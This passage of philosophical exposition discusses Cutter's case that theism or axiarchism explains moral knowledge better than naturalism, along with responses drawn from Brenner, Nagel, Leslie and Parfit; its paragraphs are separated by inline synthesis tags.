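Even if theism explains moral knowledge better than naturalism does, other views may explain it too. Cutter's axiarchism, the view that nature is ordered to the good, can be held with or without God. Theists can say that God made the world as it is because he wanted to bring about what is good. Nagel relies on purposive laws instead. Leslie and Parfit suggest that the universe might be as it is because it is good that way, with no deeper explanation.

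Cutter thinks a moral realist should want to avoid two conclusions. The first is that it is a massive coincidence if people's moral beliefs are largely correct. The second is that one can fully explain those beliefs without mentioning any moral truth. Someone could avoid one conclusion but not the other. If a spy guesses the combination of a vault and reads the documents inside, the documents explain her beliefs about them, but it was a massive coincidence that she got in. The goblins who believe in a divine Judge have the opposite problem. Evolution could not easily have given them a different belief, but no Judge helps explain the one they have.

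A theist can avoid both. In Cutter's main account, applied here to Rosa, the explanation runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to own people.
2. God perceives that this is so, and therefore believes it.
3. He wants people to believe it too, so he guides evolution or history in a way that makes it seem true to them.
4. Rosa believes it because it seems true to her.

Rosa's being right is no coincidence, because God arranged it. The wrongness of owning people helps explain God's belief that it is wrong, which in turn helps explain hers. Cutter also considers whether God enables people to perceive moral truths for themselves. He tentatively prefers the first account because false intuitions can seem just like true ones, which suggests that people have only seemings rather than perceptions of moral truth. If so, Rosa's seeming would explain her belief in the same way whether or not it was accurate,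 and the moral truth would play no direct part in the explanation.

Brenner (2018), in *Theism and Explanationist Defenses of Moral Realism*, argues that theistic explanations often mention moral facts and are worse without them. For example, "God gave people a conscience because it was good for them to have one" explains less without the word "good". However, a theist who follows Morton's rule can't rely on such an explanation if the goodness is independent of anyone's attitudes. She would have to say that God acted out of love or a desire for glory, and that the connection with moral truth comes from his perception of it.

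Cutter also suggests that some of people's natural tendencies to find certain acts wrong might be commands from God, a law "written on the heart" in St Paul's phrase. If people ought to obey God, as they ought to obey other legitimate authorities, then such a tendency would be part of what makes an act wrong. This could explain why incest is wrong even when it harms nobody, a verdict people are often sure of but can't defend. Only a theist can use this proposal, because a law of nature that pushed people towards the same verdict would not be an authority they ought to obey.

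The proposal is not much help with slavery. Cutter thinks that many moral truths, such as the wrongness of torturing innocent people, hold without any command. He also denies that every natural tendency is a command, and suggests that the tendencies that are commands may be those God intends people to act on. But people naturally tend to put their own group first. To show that this tendency isn't a command when it leads them to enslave outsiders, a theist would already need to know something about God's intentions or about right and wrong.

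Axiarchists who don't believe in God can avoid the coincidence just as well. They can say that creatures with reliable moral faculties exist because it is good that they exist. They have more trouble connecting particular moral truths with particular beliefs. They can say that people perceive moral truths directly, which Cutter thinks fits their view better than it fits naturalism. If something like a mind underlies nature, though not an all-powerful one, they may also be able to use a version of his first account. Without such a connection, the value of moral knowledge might explain why Rosa has trustworthy intuitions, but the wrongness of slavery would not help explain her intuition about slavery.

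For this reason, an argument against naturalism is not yet an argument for God, or even for a designer as such. Cutter points out that a designer with some purpose or other would be no more likely than blind nature to produce creatures with moral knowledge. Moral knowledge becomes more likely if the world aims at the good. He finds this more plausible than a world that aims at something like spaghetti, because goodness seems simpler and less arbitrary.

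A theist can argue that she has the clearer account of how goodness makes a difference. We are all familiar with people doing something because they think it is good, but it is unclear how the goodness of a result could bring it about when nobody has it in mind. Leslie and Parfit could answer that every explanation stops somewhere, and that the theist's stops at a mind whose own moral knowledge may be hard to explain. Both sides also have to explain why a world ordered toward the good contained slavery for so long. The theist can appeal to reasons God has for permitting it. Someone who agrees with Nagel can say that the laws he describes may take a very long time to produce good results, and that no one was able to speed them up.
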